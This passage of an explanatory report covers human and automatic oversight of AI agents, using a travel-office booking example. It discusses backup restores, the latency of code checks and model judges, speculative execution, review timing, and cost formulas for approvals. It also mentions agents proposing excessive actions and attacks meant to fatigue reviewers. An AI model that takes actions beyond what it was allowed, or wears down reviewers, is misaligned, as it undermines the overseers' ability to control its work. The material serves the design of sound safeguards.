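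| 12:00 | A new customer pays for booking 18 | The booking disappears, but the office still has the money |

Restoring the snapshot removes one mistake but also two pieces of valid work. It does not cancel the reservation at the wrong hotel, because that record is on the hotel's computers.

This happened to PocketOS while it was running on its three-month-old copy. Crane found that Stripe, the company that handled payments, was still billing newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane spent a day helping rental companies rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

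Restoring a snapshot can also cause problems with the host's own records. If the snapshot includes the outbox, emails that travellers have already read come back marked "not yet sent", and the host may send them again. Restoring stored idempotency keys carries the same risk of repeated actions. The office should keep the event log outside the snapshot and compare it with the restored outbox before switching the system back on.

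Railway's point-in-time recovery is a safer way to restore data. It creates a second database with the contents the original had at a chosen moment, while the original keeps running. Staff can then copy back only the records they need. For booking 17, they would look up the old hotel in the second database and leave the rail ticket and booking 18 unchanged.

Offices should practise restoring backups before they need to. Railway's guide recommends restoring a backup into a spare database and recording how long this takes and how old the backup is. A trial run can also show whether newer backups survive a restore, which matters to anyone who restores the wrong one. The guide says that restoring a volume's backup removes all newer ones, but Railway's *Backups* says that they stay on the old volume.

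Even an undo that affects only one booking has to pass the usual checks. Suppose the agent moved the traveller from a hotel at 600 to one at 450, and a colleague then used the savings to upgrade the flight from 500 to 700. The trip now costs 1,150. If the cheaper hotel turns out to be in the wrong town, restoring the old one brings the total to 1,300, which is 100 over the budget of 1,200. The host should reject that undo as invalid, and the agent can look for a hotel in the right town for at most 500. If there isn't one, a manager has to choose between giving up the flight upgrade and increasing the budget.

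## What the checks cost in time and effort

Every check delays a change, and asking a person also takes some of their attention. In the travel office, the automatic checks add seconds to the hotel change for booking 17, while a manager's approval can add twenty minutes.

### Where the delay comes from

Checks written in code are the fastest. He and Yu's policy engine averaged 11 milliseconds per proposal. Model judges are slower. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a comparison of judges, reports a median of 0.15 seconds for a decision model, the type that JevAct uses, and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra. The decision model cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, and was 1.7 percentage points less accurate on the pooled public tests. JevAct's judge cost less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, according to *Think Before You Act*.

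Sending a proposal back usually takes longer than checking it, because the agent's model has to take another step. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured average step times of 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for the open model Qwen3-32B, depending on the task. Revisions are fairly rare, though. In one airline test, JevAct flagged an average of 0.38 proposals per task, so revisions added less than half a step per task on average.

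Staging adds a moderate amount of time. When Chen and colleagues left out approval waits, model calls took 62–64% of the running time and Cordon itself took 22–23%. Waiting for other agents added little time in Mohammadi and colleagues' simulation, where even locking an order for a whole task added an average of only 112 milliseconds.

People are much slower. In Yan's study, participants who approved all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, or about 8 seconds per prompt. When a model screened the actions first, the number of prompts fell to 10, but the total time fell only to 120 seconds, probably because the model had removed the easy decisions and left the ones that needed thought. These participants were also already at the screen, and a manager who is in a meeting may take longer to respond.

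The table combines these figures for booking 17, on the assumption that each model step takes five seconds, the agent needs four steps to propose a hotel, and the first hotel is over budget.

| Part of the work | Time |
|---|---:|
| Agent finds and proposes a hotel | 20 s |
| Code rejects the hotel | 0.01 s |
| Agent proposes another | 5 s |
| Code and a large model judge approve it | 1.9 s |
| Staging, at Cordon's share of machine time | 8 s |
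| Manager decides, with nine proposals arriving each hour | 1,200 s |

Machine time is about 35 seconds, mostly for the agent's model. If the manager has to approve the change, the wait adds twenty minutes, which is 97% of the total. A rule that safely spares the manager one review would therefore save much more time than a faster judge, which would save less than two seconds.

### Working ahead with speculative execution

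Speculative execution shortens the machine time by letting a fast model work ahead of the main one. The fast model guesses the next few actions and runs them in a copy of the environment. The main model then generates its own actions, and the system commits only the guesses that match. LEAP does this in rounds of three steps:

1. The fast model drafts up to *k* actions in a row. Drafted tool calls run in the copy, so each draft can use the results of the ones before it.
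2. The main model generates its own action for the starting point and for the point after each draft, all at the same time.
3. The system commits the drafts up to the first mismatch, then the main model's own action at that point. If every draft matches, it commits them all plus one further action from the main model.

Suppose each draft has a 70% chance of matching, whatever happened before it, and the fast model drafts three actions. The possible results are:

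| Drafts that match before the first mismatch | Chance | Actions committed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 4 |

Multiplying each number of actions by its chance and adding the results gives 2.53 actions per round. The general formula is shorter:

c = 1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ

With p = 0.7 and k = 3, c = 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 ≈ 2.53. The 1 is the main model's own action, and the next three terms are the chances that at least one, two and three drafts match.

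Real rounds commit fewer actions. On TaskBench, a set of planning tasks, 70% of the compared drafts matched and *k* was 3, but Xu and colleagues measured only 1.94 actions per round. The tasks averaged five steps, so many rounds reached the end of the task before using all three drafts. The agent worked only 1.38 times as fast because a round takes longer than an ordinary step. The system has to wait for the drafts and then for the slowest of the main model's answers that it needs.

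The table shows how many times faster whole tasks ran with a fast model of 0.6 billion parameters.

| Tasks | Drafts per round | Main model Qwen3-32B | Main model Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAGI (planning) | 3 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| TaskBench (planning) | 3 | 1.38 | 1.60 |
| τ²-bench (phone support) | 2 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| BFCL (tool calls over several turns) | 2 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

The time saved ranges from 9% to 39%. The fast model first had to be trained on Qwen3-32B's past actions, which raised the share of cases where it chose the same action as the larger model from 2–25% to 64–75%. Drafts also have to be quick to produce. When Qwen3-32B drafted for itself with its reasoning switched off, it matched at least as often on the planning tasks, but the speedup was only 1.13x to 1.16x.

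Speculation didn't clearly change how many tasks the agents solved. In 16 comparisons on the two tool benchmarks, covering both main models and three sizes of fast model, the number of solved tasks rose in eight, fell in five and stayed the same in three. No difference was larger than three tasks out of 40 or 60. The main model generated every committed action itself, but generating several actions at once can slightly change its output, so a run with speculation may still differ from one without it.

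The tests used local simulated tools that answered almost instantly. When Xu and colleagues added five seconds to every tool call, the speedup with Qwen3-32B fell to 1.20 on τ²-bench and 1.02 on BFCL. A travel office that waits several seconds for each hotel's system might gain little. Discarded work also costs money, since the main model generated 16% more tokens on τ²-bench than it did without speculation.

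An earlier system looks only one step ahead but can make several guesses about that step. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tested it on chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While one player was thinking, the other guessed its move and started working on replies. With three guesses, one was right 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time. In a simulated shop, the system correctly predicted 22–38% of tool calls, but the researchers did not measure the time saved.

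For long tasks, this method can save at most p/(1 + p) of the time, where *p* is the chance that a guess is right. Even perfect guesses save only half the time, because the system overlaps steps in pairs and doesn't guess again until each pair is finished. When 54.7% of guesses are right, the limit is 35%. The measured saving was smaller, partly because guessing takes time and some positions needed little thought. LEAP can save more because it drafts several steps in a row, but the two systems were tested on different tasks.

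In both systems, a match shows only that the main model would have done the same thing. If both models choose an over-budget hotel, the guess matches, so the office still needs its budget check. Ye and colleagues also limit speculation to actions that the system can reverse or isolate, which rules out deleting records or placing orders. *AOSpec* (2026), which predicts tool results as well as actions, has a similar restriction. For booking 17, a fast model could search for hotels and fill in a draft change, but it couldn't reserve the room or send the email.

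Ye and colleagues treat a person's answer as another slow step that a system can predict. While the manager decides about H208, the agent could assume the answer will be yes, write the traveller's email and check the taxi times. The host would discard this work if the manager refused. The decision would take just as long, but less work would remain afterwards.

### Asking during the task or at the end

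An agent that stops after every step keeps interrupting its user, but one that stops only at the end may have built a lot of work on an early mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared review at the end with a few checks along the way in *When Should Users Check?*. They placed the checks using a formula that weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find a mistake later and redo the work. Unreliable or slow steps therefore get more frequent checks.

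The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. When participants found a mistake, they marked the first wrong step and the agent redid the rest.

| | Checks along the way | Review at the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per task | 229 s | 265 s |
| Participants who preferred it | 81% | 15% |

Checks along the way cut time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was 38% shorter than a review at the end, because people had to look at only the most recent steps. Overall, participants spent 13% of the time confirming results, 9% looking for mistakes and 78% waiting for the agent to work.

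In the study, six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. In an office where 3% of proposals are wrong, most checks would find nothing, so the same schedule would probably waste time. The formula can account for this if the office enters realistic error rates. The study also had no group that approved every step. In interviews before the main study, one person said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

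The results favour reviewing proposals in small batches. The office could show the manager the new hotel, its price and the draft email together, after the agent has chosen the hotel but before it arranges taxis and restaurants nearby. Three separate prompts would interrupt the manager three times. With a single review of the finished trip, rejecting the hotel could mean redoing all the later arrangements.

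Counting prompts leaves out some of the effort. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers supervised agents most visibly by reviewing their work afterwards, but also set them up in advance to avoid particular mistakes and revised plans with them before the work started. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, found that how closely people checked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the time they had. It recommends letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. For example, a manager who could rule out non-refundable rooms wouldn't have to reject three of them in a row.

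Confirmation steps can also slow down an agent that works through screens made for people. *Affora* (2026) tested interface designs with such agents and found that extra confirmations and multi-step forms made them do more work. Error messages that gave an explicit remedy helped them recover. An "Are you sure?" box is therefore of little use if the agent clicks it. The confirmation should go to a person, and the agent should get a message that states the remedy, such as "choose a hotel at 700 or less".

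### Reviewers who cannot judge a technical change

A quick review helps little if the reviewer can't understand what they are shown. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examines 18 public accounts by people who built software with AI and had to fix results they didn't want. A list of changed lines would not have helped one woman with no programming experience, who rebuilt her project three times because she couldn't read the generated code well enough to see what had broken.

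Advice from other people could fail in the same way. In one account, a reviewer made two suggestions. The user followed the one that could go straight into an instruction to the AI and abandoned the other, which required the user's own judgement.

Sato found a similar pattern in people's requests to the AI, which worked better when they included a condition that anyone could check against the result. The founder of a company that makes design software wrote six text prompts without getting the screen he wanted, then attached a sketch of the layout and got the screen within two more attempts. Text requests can also be checkable, such as one that asks for a test to accompany a fix.

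The evidence is limited. Users described their own experiences afterwards, only two accounts clearly show someone receiving help they couldn't use, and the analysts knew how each attempt had ended when they classified it. In one account, the AI followed a checkable condition at first but later stopped. Sato couldn't reproduce this in 23 usable trials with two current models, so the cause remains unclear.

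For the travel office, the practical lesson is to write previews as conditions the manager can judge. A manager can accept or reject "Total 1,150, budget 1,200, no refund after booking", unlike a change to a database field. More detail doesn't necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps.

### When a review pays for itself

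The office's rule for choosing which proposals need a person, pdL > c, also gives the smallest error worth guarding against. Review pays when an uncaught error costs more than:

L = c / (pd)

Suppose a review costs $5 (*c*), 3% of proposals are wrong (*p*) and the reviewer catches 80% of those (*d*). Each review then prevents an average of 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 errors, so it breaks even when an error would cost 5 / 0.024, or about $208. Review would be worthwhile for a $650 non-refundable room but not for a $40 cancellation fee. The 3% should be the error rate after the automatic checks, which already remove some mistakes.

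The 80% is optimistic compared with the published tests.

| Share of errors caught | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---:|
| 80%, as assumed | $208 |
| 59.6%, by Yan's participants who approved every action | $280 |
| 13.6%, by Anthropic's testers | $1,225 |

A quick look may be better value than a careful review. At $60 an hour, the 8 seconds that Yan's participants spent on each prompt cost about 13 cents. If a quick look catches 59.6% of errors, it saves money when an error would cost more than about $7. The $5 review catches another 20.4% of errors for an extra $4.87, so it is better value than the quick look only when an error would cost more than about $800. But seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were excessive, and people may well miss more errors when errors are rare.

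The rule leaves out delay and wrong refusals, which can be added to the cost of each review:

L = (c + w + (1 − p)fR) / (pd)

Here *w* is the cost of the delay, *f* is the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses and *R* is the cost of each wrong refusal. Yan's participants who reviewed every action refused 5.9% of the actions the task required. At that rate, if the delay costs $2 and a wrong refusal costs $10, the break-even point rises from $208 to about $316.

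Reviewer fatigue is harder to include because *d* can fall when requests are frequent or hurried. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around agents, also warns of this. Attackers could exploit the fatigue, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. The rule also uses averages, so it can understate the case for review when a rare error would ruin the office.

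### Check first or undo later

Designers disagree about how much an agent should be able to do before anyone approves it. Those who want a check on every write point out that undoing a change comes too late to prevent some effects, and that errors spread, as when one false report led to calendar entries for a flight nobody had booked. Those who prefer to let the agent act freely and rely on good undo reply that most proposals are right, that tired reviewers miss many of the wrong ones, and that reversing a change can take little time or effort.

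One of Ye and colleagues' experiments supports letting a model act without approval when its mistakes are easy to overwrite. In the first version, a slow model adjusted a setting that controls how a computer shares its processor among programs, and took 10 to 15 seconds for each decision. In the second, a fast model changed the setting every second without waiting for approval, and the slow model's decisions overwrote the fast model's. The second version found the best setting in about 13 seconds instead of 200, and cost 0.17 cents instead of 2.18. But a bad setting lasted only seconds and affected nobody outside the test, unlike a wrong hotel booking.

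The two sides have less to disagree about when code does the checking. A budget check that takes milliseconds can run on every write, even if the office could easily undo the change. The real choice is when to use a person's time, and a good undo affects it by lowering *L*. If the office notices a share *n* of errors in time, undoing one costs *U* and an unnoticed one costs *H*, then:

L = nU + (1 − n)H

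Suppose a wrong entry in the office's own records costs $2 to correct, but $600 if nobody notices it before the trip. If staff notice 95% of such errors in time, the average loss is about $32, below the $208 break-even point. If they notice only half, the average loss is $301, and reviewing entries before the commit saves money. Undo only helps when staff notice the error in time, so an office that relies on it also has to look for errors after the commit.

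*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) divides actions in a similar way. Logging and a check afterwards may be enough for low-risk steps, while transfers, deletions and messages to outsiders generally need a preview or approval. For the travel office, the division could be:

| Effect | Suitable control |
|---|---|
| Searching for hotels, changing a draft | Act freely and keep a log |
| Changing the office's own records | Code checks first, then commit and undo if necessary |
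| Reserving a room with free cancellation | Code checks first, then cancel if necessary |
| Booking a non-refundable room | Code checks and a person's approval first |
| Sending a routine email to the traveller | Hold until the booking commits, then check the recipient and facts |
| Sending private data, deleting records that have no backup | A person's approval first, or refuse |

An effect can move from one row to another. If H208 allows free cancellation until 18:00, the office can reserve the room in the morning and correct a mistake at no cost. After 18:00, the same reservation is non-refundable, so a manager should look at it first.
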